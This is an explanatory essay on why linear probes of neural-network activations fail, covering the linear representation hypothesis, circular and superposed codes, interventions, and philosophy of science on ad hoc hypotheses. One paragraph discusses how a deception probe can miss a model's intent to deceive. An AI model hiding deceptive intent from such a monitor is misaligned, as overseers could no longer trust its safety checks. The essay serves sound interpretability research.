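# Nonlinear and Multidimensional Features as Explanations for Failed Linear Probes

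## What a failed linear probe shows and leaves open

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on the numbers a neural network computes internally, to test whether they carry information about a concept such as the sentiment of a sentence, the day of the week or the position of a piece on a game board. The method is closely associated with the linear representation hypothesis (LRH), the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of those numbers. The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, while the weak version covers only some. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that 612 papers had used the term by the end of 2025, 447 of them from that year.

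When a linear probe scores near chance on a concept that the network seems to handle well, a common explanation is that the network represents the concept in a form the probe cannot read. There are real examples of such forms. Some language models place days and months on a circle, and some recurrent networks store information in a vector's magnitude rather than its direction. But the same explanation can be given for any failed probe, so it has little value unless it comes with a prediction that could itself fail. Without such a prediction, no result could count against the hypothesis that the network represents the concept.

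### Training and scoring a probe

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The list often has thousands of entries, so one can picture an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

To train a probe for positive sentiment, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, leaves the model itself unchanged, and saves the activation at one layer and one token for each sentence. The probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

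score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until positive sentences tend to score above zero and negative ones below. The points where the score equals zero form a flat boundary, called a hyperplane. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training as a search for a hyperplane that separates the "feature present" activations from the "feature absent" ones. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this hyperplane, and under the LRH its direction is the feature.

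A probe's accuracy is informative only on examples outside its training set, because a probe with thousands of weights and a few hundred training sentences can fit almost any labelling, even a random one. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests whether Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, encodes facts about industrial machines, such as whether a fault is present and of which type. The probe uses only the 256 directions along which activations vary most, and the procedure recomputes those directions for each split of the data so that no test example influences its own measurement. A small nonlinear network, given the same data, serves as a reference. The researchers also asked the model directly about the same test items. Its answers were unreliable where the probe's were reliable, which suggests that the model encodes the concept but fails to report it.

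Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the place inside it, the feature and the data. The claim then holds if there exist weights and a constant that keep the average error on that data within a stated tolerance. For a classifier scored right or wrong, average error is one minus accuracy. A successful probe provides such weights, but a failed one shows only that training on one particular sample did not find them.

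### Reading a feature and using it

High accuracy on new examples shows that a probe can recover the feature from the activation, but not that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues treat these as two separate claims, one about how a representation forms and one about how later computation uses it, and they criticize the LRH literature for often conflating them.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) shows that a probe's score and the model's output can depend on different internal components. The experiment traced which components feed each one, then switched off each group. Removing the components that fed only the probe lowered its score, but the model's text never changed in three of four comparisons and changed a quarter of the time in the fourth. Removing the components that fed only the output changed the text every time and barely affected the probe's score.

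Even a successful linear probe is weak evidence that a network represents a concept linearly. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated an untrained network with random weights, whose inputs depended on two hidden quantities. Once a layer had about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both quantities almost perfectly, because a linear combination of enough random nonlinear features can approximate nearly any smooth target. They then tested the reverse direction, predicting the activations linearly from the two quantities. This explained 99% of the activations' variance in a network trained with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the random network. The reverse test separates the two networks well, but it is also linear. Kutluozen et al. acknowledge that a concept encoded faithfully along a curve would also score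 low, so a low score can't distinguish an orderly curved representation from a disordered one.

To show that a network uses the information in an activation, researchers change the activation partway through a run and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. In the standard method, called an interchange intervention, they run the network on a "base" input but replace part of its activation with the value it would have had for a different "source" input.

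*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and computes logical AND, answering "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so the first unit equals 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and the second equals 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. The output adds the two units, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is above zero, which is correct for all four input combinations.

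Suppose the hypothesis is that the first unit stores the first input and the second unit stores the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the first unit's value from the source run into the base run should make the network output "true", because both units would then store a 1. But the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network outputs "false". The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps that give the output the hypothesis predicts. Of the sixteen pairs of base and source, only this one fails, so the IIA is 15/16, or 94%.

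If we rotate the hidden pair back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate, and rotate the result forward again, the sum becomes 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08. The answer is then "true", and all sixteen swaps succeed. The network did store its two inputs separately, but along axes that did not line up with its units, so the first verdict depended on an arbitrary choice of axes.

In a real network, nobody knows the angle beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, finds it by gradient descent. It adjusts a rotation of the whole activation until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates produces the outputs that the proposed algorithm predicts. The researcher fixes the number of coordinates in advance. Because DAS can swap several coordinates together, it can handle a feature that needs a plane, but it still swaps only flat subspaces. The formal definition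 in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) is broader and allows any invertible translation in place of a rotation, which brings its own difficulties.

### Four points that no line can separate

Exclusive or (XOR) is the standard example of information that is present in an activation but that a linear probe can't extract. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" when they differ. The points (0, 1) and (1, 0) are "yes", and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are "no".

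A linear probe would need weights w₁, w₂ and a constant b that give the two "yes" points scores above zero and the two "no" points scores of zero or below. For the "yes" points this means w₂ + b > 0 and w₁ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. For the "no" points it means b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These two sums contradict each other, so no such probe exists, however much data one collects. A linear probe can still classify three of the four points correctly. Ordinary logistic regression does worse when trained on equal numbers of the four points, because it sets both weights to zero and gives every point a probability of one half.

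A linear probe can't compute the XOR of two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, from those inputs alone. It can if their product x₁x₂ is added as a third coordinate, because the label then equals the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Nonlinear units in the next layer of a network can supply such a coordinate, so a linear probe may fail on a feature at one layer and succeed at the next.

In the example, a linear probe reads both x₁ and x₂ perfectly, but this does not settle whether the network also represents whether they differ or only holds the two values needed to work this out. Geiger and colleagues found cases of both. They trained one network on an XOR-type task, in which the answer is "yes" if two pairs of items are both equal or both unequal. DAS located the intermediate facts "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with an IIA of 100%, and these did not break down into the identities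 of the single items. In a language model that classified whether one sentence entails another, DAS also reached 100% for the relation between the two words that differed, but that supposed relation turned out to be two word identities stored next to each other. A nonlinear probe that recovers XOR from x₁ and x₂ may likewise be doing the last step of the computation itself.

### What has to hold before a failure counts

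A researcher who expects a linear probe to succeed relies on several assumptions at once:

- The network represents the concept.
- The labels match the variable that the network itself computes.
- The probe reads the right layer and the right token.
- The data suffice to find the boundary.
- The code is linear.

Each of these fails in practice. *PoolBench* (2026) compares linear probes with small nonlinear ones on three language models of seven to nine billion parameters. For the hard concepts, many of them syntactic, both kinds of probe stay close to chance. This gives no evidence that the models encode those concepts nonlinearly, though the comparison covers only nonlinear probes of the size tested. The choice of labels has also caused probes to fail. In a network trained on the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces did poorly until researchers relabelled the pieces from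 the point of view of the player to move. The choice of layer matters too. Lee and colleagues cite a broad study of traits such as truthfulness and sycophancy in which probes worked best at the 15th of 28 layers, so probing only the last layer would have understated what the model encodes.

A shortage of data is the hardest explanation to rule out when a probe fails. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) tests whether activations carry signs of particular misconceptions. A nonlinear probe never beat the linear one by more than 0.012 on a score from 0 to 1, and it did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. The paper adds that a larger probe or more data might still exploit nonlinear structure, but warns that a larger probe may overfit with only 565 examples. The caveat about larger probes and more data is correct, but it would be just as correct after a second null result with ten times the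 data, so it cannot count as evidence for a nonlinear code.

The five assumptions together imply that the probe will succeed. Its failure therefore shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics at the start of the twentieth century. When a prediction fails, he wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*). The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge and held that one can keep any belief by making drastic enough changes to other beliefs. Philosophers call the combined result the Duhem–Quine problem.

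A researcher can therefore blame a failed probe on the linearity assumption, blame it on the labels, or give up the claim that the network represents the concept, all without breaking any rule of logic. Choosing between these responses requires a standard for telling good repairs from bad ones, which philosophers of science have developed mostly through examples involving two planets.

### Neptune and Vulcan

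By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path predicted by Newton's theory of gravity. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) recounts how astronomers tried to explain the discrepancy. Alexis Bouvard, who had computed the tables of the planet's motion, blamed the oldest observations, until new ones departed from his tables too. Others suggested a collision with a comet, a medium that slowed the planet, or a massive moon, but none of these fitted the record. Urbain Le Verrier assumed an unseen planet and calculated where it had to be. His final prediction, dated 31 August 1846, gave a longitude of 325°58′ and said the planet should show a visible disc. On the night of 23 September, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest in Berlin found Neptune at 326°57′, just under one degree away.

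Le Verrier later found a similar discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun advances 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. He proposed that another unseen planet, which he named Vulcan, orbited inside Mercury's path. He calculated its orbit and announced dates when it should pass in front of the Sun. When it did not appear, he adjusted the orbit and announced new dates. Astronomers searched for Vulcan during eclipses until 1908 and never found it. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity explained the 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

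Both repairs protected Newton's theory by changing an assumption about what the solar system contains, and both gave astronomers a place to look. Because they had the same form, only observation could distinguish them.

In the chapter *Falsifiability* of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper accepts an added hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable, so that the system rules out more than it did before. The Neptune hypothesis meets this standard, and Popper used it as an example of a legitimate way to rescue a theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes. His example of an ad hoc repair was FitzGerald and Lorentz's proposal that moving bodies contract, which he thought only restored agreement with the measurements. He made an exception for small local excuses, such as one faulty measurement that nobody can repeat. Blaming a failed probe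 on a corrupted data file would fall under this exception. Popper also let scientists change a definition, but only if they treated the result as a new system and tested it afresh.

Vulcan also passes Popper's rule, since it was testable. Imre Lakatos, Popper's colleague at the London School of Economics, set a stricter standard. In *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970), he judges a series of theories, each of which repairs the one before. The series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some novel fact, and empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those predictions. A series that fails either condition is degenerating. Neptune met both conditions, while Vulcan met only the theoretical one. Lakatos also described a repair that resolves a contradiction by "content-decreasing (linguistic) reinterpretation", which changes the theory's wording so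 that it predicts less.

Lakatos was more patient than Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that, in his view, scientists may keep a central idea for a while without a testable repair, and a degenerating series can recover. Someone who suspects a nonlinear code behind a failed probe may therefore keep looking for it, but shouldn't treat the suspicion as a finding in the meantime. The 20-degree rotation in the AND network shows how little is needed to turn a suspicion into a finding. It specified an exact change of axes, which committed its proponents to predicting the outcome of sixteen swaps.

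### Two rescues that people confuse

Researchers who appeal to nonlinear or multidimensional features may be defending either of two claims, and the defences pull in different directions.

Explaining a failed probe by saying that the code is nonlinear keeps the first assumption on the list, that the model represents the concept, and drops the last, that the representation is linear. If this explanation is right, the strong LRH is false, because the network uses a feature that no direction captures. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, offers a similar explanation for failures of a related technique. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to activations to push a model towards some behaviour, and for some behaviours it works badly. Braun tested 36 sets of questions on Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering is less reliable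 when the training examples give inconsistent directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour overlap along the steering direction. He concludes that the behaviours often have nonlinear representations, which a single direction approximates poorly. These two warning signs are useful and testable, but they show only that one direction fits badly. That could also happen if the behaviour had several unrelated causes in the model, or no stable representation at all. To favour a curve over these alternatives, someone has to specify the curve and show that moving along it steers the model better.

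"Linear includes multidimensional" defends the LRH by conceding that one direction is too few and letting a feature occupy a plane or a larger flat subspace. A circle of weekdays, which had looked like a counterexample, then fits the hypothesis. This changes the definition, so under Popper's rule about definitions, the new version needs its own limit. Every activation lies in some flat subspace, even if only the whole space, so a hypothesis that allows subspaces of any size, with points arranged in any way inside them, excludes nothing and would count even XOR as linear. Lee and colleagues find a similar looseness in the weak LRH, whose defenders can answer every counterexample with "that wasn't one of the *some* features!"

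Whether a circular feature explains a probe's failure depends on the type of probe. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, no single weighted sum can put them in order, because Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle but six steps apart on a line from 1 to 7. A linear regression that predicts the number of the day will therefore do badly. The usual probe for seven classes computes seven weighted sums, one per day, and picks the largest. Without noise, it classifies every day correctly, since a straight line can separate any one of the seven points from the other six, so the circle would not explain this probe's failure. Both probes can fail on XOR-type codes and on codes in which only the length of the vector matters. A researcher who attributes a failed probe to geometry has to name a geometry that would make that particular probe fail.

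A developer might offer a deception probe that finds nothing as evidence that a model is safe. The model may not represent any intent to deceive, but the probe would also find nothing if its training labels had captured play-acted lies rather than the variable that drives real ones, if it read the wrong token, or if the model encoded the intent nonlinearly. The ablations in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* give another reason for caution, because they changed the model's output completely while the probe's score hardly moved. A negative result deserves more trust if the probe has already caught known cases of deception at the same layer, in kinds of text it was not trained on. Critics can respond to any negative result from a linear probe by saying that the model may use a nonlinear code. A developer can act on that objection only if the critics specify what shape the code might have and a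 test that could show the shape is absent.

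## How the linear hypothesis has been restated, and what each version rules out

Researchers have restated the linear representation hypothesis several times since 2022, and a result that refutes one version may not refute another. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that it is "not one hypothesis but a family of claims". Whether a circular code counts against the hypothesis or fits it depends on the version.

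### Features as directions

The term became popular through Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction W in activation space, and if the network represents several features at once by adding their directions, each multiplied by the feature's value x:

activation = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The features may be complicated functions of the input. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

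If this formula holds for how a network represents coloured shapes, colour and shape each contribute their own vector. Changing blue to red must then shift the activation by the same amount in the same direction, whether the shape is a square or a circle. Different shifts would refute the claim for those features. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) uses a score, R², to measure how well a sum of separate parts reproduces the activations. In one illustration, with two concepts of 24 values each, 48 vectors rebuild all 576 combinations exactly, which gives a score of 1. In another, with six values per concept, the parts are not enough to rebuild the combinations exactly.

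A linear probe does not perform this test. Imagine a layer with four units, one each for red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. A probe for "red" can give a weight of 1 to the first two units and always be right. But changing a blue square to a red one switches off the third unit and switches on the first, while changing a blue circle to a red one switches off the fourth and switches on the second, so the two shifts involve entirely different units. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on interpretability, makes the same point about a similar toy code, where a linear probe could predict "red" even though the network has no "red" feature. *Beyond Decodability* reports that vision models trained from scratch often behave this way. Probes could read their features, but the activations could lack the additive structure that the models needed to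 handle new combinations.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and they discuss three definitions. If a feature can be any function of the input, the hypothesis cannot fail. Each number in an activation is a function of the input, and the activation is the sum of those numbers multiplied by the coordinate axes, so every network's representations count as linear. If features are properties that people understand, researchers can test a list of them but will miss any that nobody has thought of. Elhage and colleagues prefer a third definition, which they concede is slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Because a neuron is a direction, this definition guarantees linearity in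 the large network and leaves only smaller networks to test.

They also write that one can see even nonlinear codes as linear ones with "more exotic features". A defender could use this to dismiss the XOR example, arguing that the layer is linear in the two inputs and that "they differ" was never one of its features. A failed probe can count against the 2022 version only if someone has fixed the list of features before looking at the activations.

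### All features, or only some

In 2024 Lewis Smith pointed out that this definition does not specify how many features it covers. He introduced the distinction between the strong and weak versions, which Lee and colleagues adopt.

One confirmed counterexample refutes the strong version. The main candidates are the magnitude codes of recurrent networks and the circular codes of language models. The strong version covers only features that the network uses, so a critic needs to show the shape of the feature and also intervene on it to show that the network uses it.

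The weak version is that some features have a direction, so refuting it would require showing that no feature in any network does. One example is enough to prove it. In Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, for instance, researchers found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. The weak version is therefore true, but it doesn't predict whether any other feature has a direction, so a failed probe is not evidence for or against it.

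Evidence for one feature does not necessarily apply to another with the same name. Lee and colleagues compare two studies of "gender", one of word pairs such as "king" and "queen" and the other of gender bias in sentences about a nurse. Finding a direction for the first would not imply that the second has one. Developers also keep replacing the models, whereas physicists can rely on the universe staying the same while they collect evidence.

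### From lines to planes

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) divide the hypothesis into two claims. The first is that every representation lies along a line. The second is that a model's activation is a sparse sum of representations, with only a few of the many possible ones active at a time. They reject the first claim and keep the second.

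In their replacement, the multidimensional superposition hypothesis, a feature may occupy several directions if it is irreducible. Roughly, this means that no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They write the old and new hypotheses as

old: activation = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + …

new: activation = V₁**f**₁ + V₂**f**₂ + …

In the old formula, each f is a single number and each v is a direction. In the new one, each **f** can be a short list of numbers, and V is a matrix that maps the list into its own low-dimensional subspace. Both formulas require different features to be nearly perpendicular.

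Engels and colleagues call the new hypothesis a "stricter version" of the old one, even though they designed it to admit circles. Half of the claim is easy to confirm. A point on a circle has two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, and each can serve as a one-dimensional feature with its own perpendicular direction. The old formula never required its features to be unrelated, so it already covers the circle and, in the same way, everything else that fits the new formula.

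To be stricter, the new hypothesis must also exclude something the old one allows, but its formula alone does not. A one-dimensional feature has no parts to split, so it is trivially irreducible. Cosine and sine therefore satisfy the new formula as two separate features, just as they satisfied the old one. The extra strictness comes from the accompanying text, which describes the new hypothesis as positing independence between features. Cosine and sine are not independent, because a cosine of 1 forces the sine to be 0, so they must form one two-dimensional feature.

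With that condition, the new hypothesis is stricter than the old formula. It is still looser than the claim that every representation lies along a line, which ruled out a single variable represented as a circle. A researcher who explains a failed probe by saying the feature lies in a plane gives up the line claim for a looser one. The new version could be disproved by a network that used an irreducible feature needing hundreds of dimensions. Because "low-dimensional" has no numerical definition here, whoever runs the test has to set the limit first.

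A circle in the activations does not by itself refute the line claim either. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of which words appear in Wikipedia passages. Each of the 10,000 input features recorded only whether one word was present, so every feature was one-dimensional by construction. The directions for the twelve months still formed a circle, because months close together in the year tend to appear in the same passages. Refuting the line claim requires showing that a network uses position on the circle as a single variable.

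### Olah's two conditions

Chris Olah, a co-author of the 2022 paper, responded to the work on circles in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The earlier definition, he wrote, had run together two ideas: that features are one-dimensional, and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He dropped the first and kept the second, which he expressed as two conditions:

- **Composition as addition:** the network represents several features at once by adding their vectors.
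- **Intensity as scaling:** a stronger presence of a feature multiplies its vector by a larger number.

The scaling condition restricts how a circle can represent weekdays. The angle must determine the day, and the distance from zero may change only how strongly that day is present. A sentence that weakly suggests Tuesday should therefore produce an activation at Tuesday's angle but closer to zero. The condition would fail if the angle drifted towards Wednesday as the suggestion weakened. It does fail for recurrent networks that use magnitude to store position, so those networks are a more serious counterexample to Olah's version than any circle.

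The scaling condition is harder to apply to features with no degrees or ambiguous ones. Longitude could count as an intensity, with places further east scoring higher, or as content, with each place needing its own angle. Lee and colleagues list longitude among the features for which researchers have found linear representations. Those findings fit the first reading but not necessarily the second. Prieto and colleagues draw a related distinction between features that encode whether something is present and features that encode a value. Anyone testing the condition should decide beforehand which kind of feature they are testing.

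Olah considered a third condition, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise. He left it out because he was unsure how to formalise it and whether it belonged in the definition. Without it, a failed linear probe does not contradict his version of the hypothesis, even for a one-dimensional feature.

Whether the change was a retreat or a clarification depends on the part of the definition. On dimensionality, Olah retreated, because his version permits multidimensional features, which the definition published in 2022 excluded by giving each feature a single direction. The 2022 paper did point readers to an appendix on multidimensional features, but Olah admits that the team never published it, and an unpublished appendix cannot rule anything out. Still, Elhage and colleagues were open to revising definitions before the circles were found, and cited a book by Lakatos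 on the value of doing so in a footnote. Olah cites Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, which is about how mathematicians revise definitions in response to counterexamples.

Olah also clarified the role of addition and scaling, which were implicit in the 2022 formula. He now said that if they failed, it would be "back to the drawing board" for a large number of questions. Stating in advance what would refute a hypothesis would satisfy Popper. Lakatos would also ask for a novel prediction. The faint Tuesday could serve as one, but Olah reports no test of it in his note.

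### One model, one layer, one feature

Lee and colleagues respond to the looseness of the weak version by tying each claim to one model, location, feature and set of data, with a stated tolerance ε. In symbols, the claim holds if some weights W and constants b satisfy

average error(W × activation + b, correct label) ≤ ε

This covers how a representation is formed. For its use, the definition requires that a specified intervention on the activation change the output as a different value of the feature would. Adding a steering vector and swapping a subspace with DAS are both such interventions. The formation claim is false if no weights reach the tolerance, and the use claim is false if the intervention does not produce the predicted change.

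Whether a feature counts as linearly represented depends on the error tolerance and how the labels are coded, so both need to be fixed before seeing the results. On the four XOR points, the best linear probe classifies three correctly, an error of 0.25, so XOR is linearly represented with a tolerance of 0.3 but not with 0.2. The weekday circle passes when the days are coded as seven classes but can fail when they are coded as the numbers 1 to 7.

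The kind of error also affects what the network can compute. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) distinguishes features that a weighted sum recovers with small error on every input from features that a flat boundary merely separates. With features of the first kind, the next layer can compute whether both or either of two features is present, and a weighted sum can again recover the result. With features of the second kind, the activations may lie so close to the boundary that no layer can do this. A probe can therefore read a feature with perfect accuracy even when the network's next layer cannot combine it with others.

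Lee and colleagues' definition gives up a good deal of generality, because a result for one feature in one model at one layer may not hold at another layer or in another model. Earlier work gives some support for this caution. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test ("a is to b as c is to what?") but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Researchers can recover generality by proposing a law about which cases will be linear. According to the survey, Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between pairs that often occur together in training data, such as countries and capitals, but not between rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. A law linking frequency to linearity would make predictions for models nobody has yet examined, and researchers could use the definition to check each one.

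Their definition also drops addition. Its formation part requires only that a weighted sum can recover the label, so the four-unit colour code satisfies it, and so does the random network in which Kutluozen and colleagues' probe recovered both hidden quantities. For any single feature, the definition is easier to refute than the weak version, but it permits representations that Elhage's and Olah's versions exclude. Many papers cite the general hypothesis to justify using linear probes or sparse autoencoders on a new model. Under the narrower definition, they would first have to show that the hypothesis holds for that model.

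### Stored by addition but hidden from the probe

Elhage and colleagues argued that linear representation makes features "linearly accessible", so that a neuron in the next layer can pick one out in a single step. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility. By their definitions, features are linearly represented if a network stores them by adding vectors, and linearly accessible if a weighted sum can recover them.

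A layer with a single unit illustrates the difference. Suppose it stores two yes/no features, z₁ and z₂, as

activation = z₁ + 2z₂

The four combinations give 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a lookup table recovers both features exactly. The feature z₁ is "yes" at 1 and 3 and "no" at 0 and 2, and no single threshold separates those pairs. With ten features weighted 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, a lookup table still recovers every feature, but the best linear probe for the first feature is right only 50.1% of the time if all combinations are equally common. The network still satisfies the 2022 formula, because it stores every feature along a direction and combines features by addition.

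Real networks are unlikely to pack features so precisely, but milder crowding has a similar effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two rarely active features that share one dimension, which a network can represent with opposite signs. A linear decoder can explain at most half of either feature's variance, because the other feature contributes half of the shared dimension's variance. A decoder that sets negative values to zero makes errors only when both features are active, so the share of variance it fails to explain approaches zero as the features become rarer. Prieto and colleagues call this nonlinear superposition.

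Garg and colleagues calculate how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read its features accurately. Let m be the number of features the layer can store and k the largest number active at once. A probe for one feature also picks up some of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with the probe's weights. To keep the total error below ε when k features are active, each overlap must stay below roughly ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about √(log m / d), so d has to be around k² log m / ε². They also prove a lower bound of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), so no other arrangement of directions can need much less width. A suitable nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions. Ignoring logarithms, if inputs contain ten times as many active features, the layer must be about ten times wider for the nonlinear decoder and about a hundred times wider for linear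 probes.

The same lower bound holds for yes/no features and probes with a threshold. It is a worst-case guarantee, covering every feature and every combination of up to k of them. If a layer is too narrow, some probe must fail on some input, but the theorem does not imply that any particular probe will score near chance. Crowding could explain a failed probe, but that needs evidence in each case.

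Experiments can in principle provide that evidence, because crowding and a nonlinear code respond to them differently. In the one-unit example, adding 1 to the activation changes z₁ from "no" to "yes" whatever the value of z₂, so steering works where the probe fails, provided later layers can decode the result. With XOR, no single added vector flips every label correctly. Researchers can also sort the inputs by the value of the other feature and train a separate probe on each group. With crowding by addition, the same weight works in both groups and only the threshold changes, from 0.5 to 2.5 in the example, whereas with XOR the weight changes sign.

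Garg and colleagues also show that, contrary to a common assumption, a successful probe's weights need not point along the direction in which the network stores the feature. Suppose a network represents "cat" by adding (1, 0) to the activation and "happy" by adding (1, 1). The correct probe for "cat" has the weights (1, −1), which give 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Garg and colleagues construct cases in which the probe weights and the stored direction are almost perpendicular. Yao and colleagues add that stretching or skewing the coordinates changes stored directions and probe weights differently, so comparing them by angle requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles.

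An influential version by Park and colleagues (2024) supplied such an assumption. According to Lee and colleagues, it combined three claims about a concept such as gender: that word pairs like "king" and "queen" differ along a shared direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it. It united the three through a special way of measuring angles, but the proof applied only to a model's last layer. Park and colleagues also found that directions for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular, which seemed to support the theory until other researchers found the same for random concepts. Directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular anyway.

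### How far a failed probe moves the odds

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a failed probe should change our beliefs. Suppose a researcher probes one layer for a yes/no concept in each of 1,000 imaginary cases. The layer encodes the concept linearly in 600 cases, nonlinearly in 200, and not at all in 200. Suppose also that the probe fails in 10% of the linear cases, because of poor labels or too little data, and in all 400 others.

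Of the 460 failures, 60 come from linear codes, 200 from absent concepts and 200 from nonlinear codes. The probability of a nonlinear code has risen from 20% to 43%, and so has the probability that the concept is absent. The odds between these two hypotheses are still even, because the failure was equally likely under both. Other evidence can shift those odds. For instance, if the model answers questions about the concept correctly, it probably encodes the concept somewhere, though not necessarily at the layer in question.

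Suppose that 20 of the 200 nonlinear cases use one specific code. In a named plane, activations for "no" lie on a small ring and activations for "yes" lie on a larger ring around the same centre. The two rings have the same average position, so ordinary logistic regression finds no useful weights. If the model uses this code, moving an activation from the outer ring to the inner one, at the same angle, should change its answer from "yes" to "no". Suppose this prediction succeeds in 80% of the ring cases and, by luck, in 5% of all others.

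| What the layer holds | At the start | Probe fails | Probe fails, intervention works | Probe fails, intervention fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear code | 600 | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| Nothing about the concept | 200 | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| The two rings | 20 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Some other nonlinear code | 180 | 180 | 9 | 171 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 38 | 422 |

If the intervention works, the probability of the ring code rises from 4% to 42%, while that of absence falls from 43% to 26%. The probability of the other nonlinear codes also falls, from 39% to 24%, because they did not predict the result. If the intervention fails, the probability of the ring code falls to about 1%. The probability that the code is nonlinear in some way falls only from 43% to 41%, because the ring code accounted for just 4 of those 43 points.

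A proponent can make the general claim easier to refute by listing the codes it includes. If the 200 nonlinear cases were divided among ten codes, with 20 cases each, and ten independent tests like this one all failed, the odds of a nonlinear code versus absence would fall from even to about one to five. The list must be fixed before testing begins, because a proponent who could add an eleventh code after the tenth failure could avoid accepting those odds.

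## What happens when any nonlinear decoder is allowed

When a linear probe fails, researchers often train a nonlinear one next. A small neural network can read the XOR and two-ring codes that a weighted sum cannot, but its success does not by itself show that the model represents the concept in a nonlinear form. A decoder with enough parameters can also succeed by computing the concept on its own or by memorising its training data. In 2019 and 2020, language-model researchers proposed several ways to distinguish these cases. None solved the problem, and in 2025 it also appeared in intervention experiments, which were supposed to avoid it.

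### Random labels as a yardstick

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe does when there is nothing linguistic to find. In the real task, the probe predicted which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word had from the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it fixed, so "cat" might always have tag 17. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

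| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task, part-of-speech tagging, and by 21.6 points on the random one. The 0.1-point lead is therefore poor evidence for nonlinear structure in ELMo, since the larger probe's greater capacity to memorise would explain it. Testing on new sentences does not reveal this kind of memorising, because the same words appear in them too.

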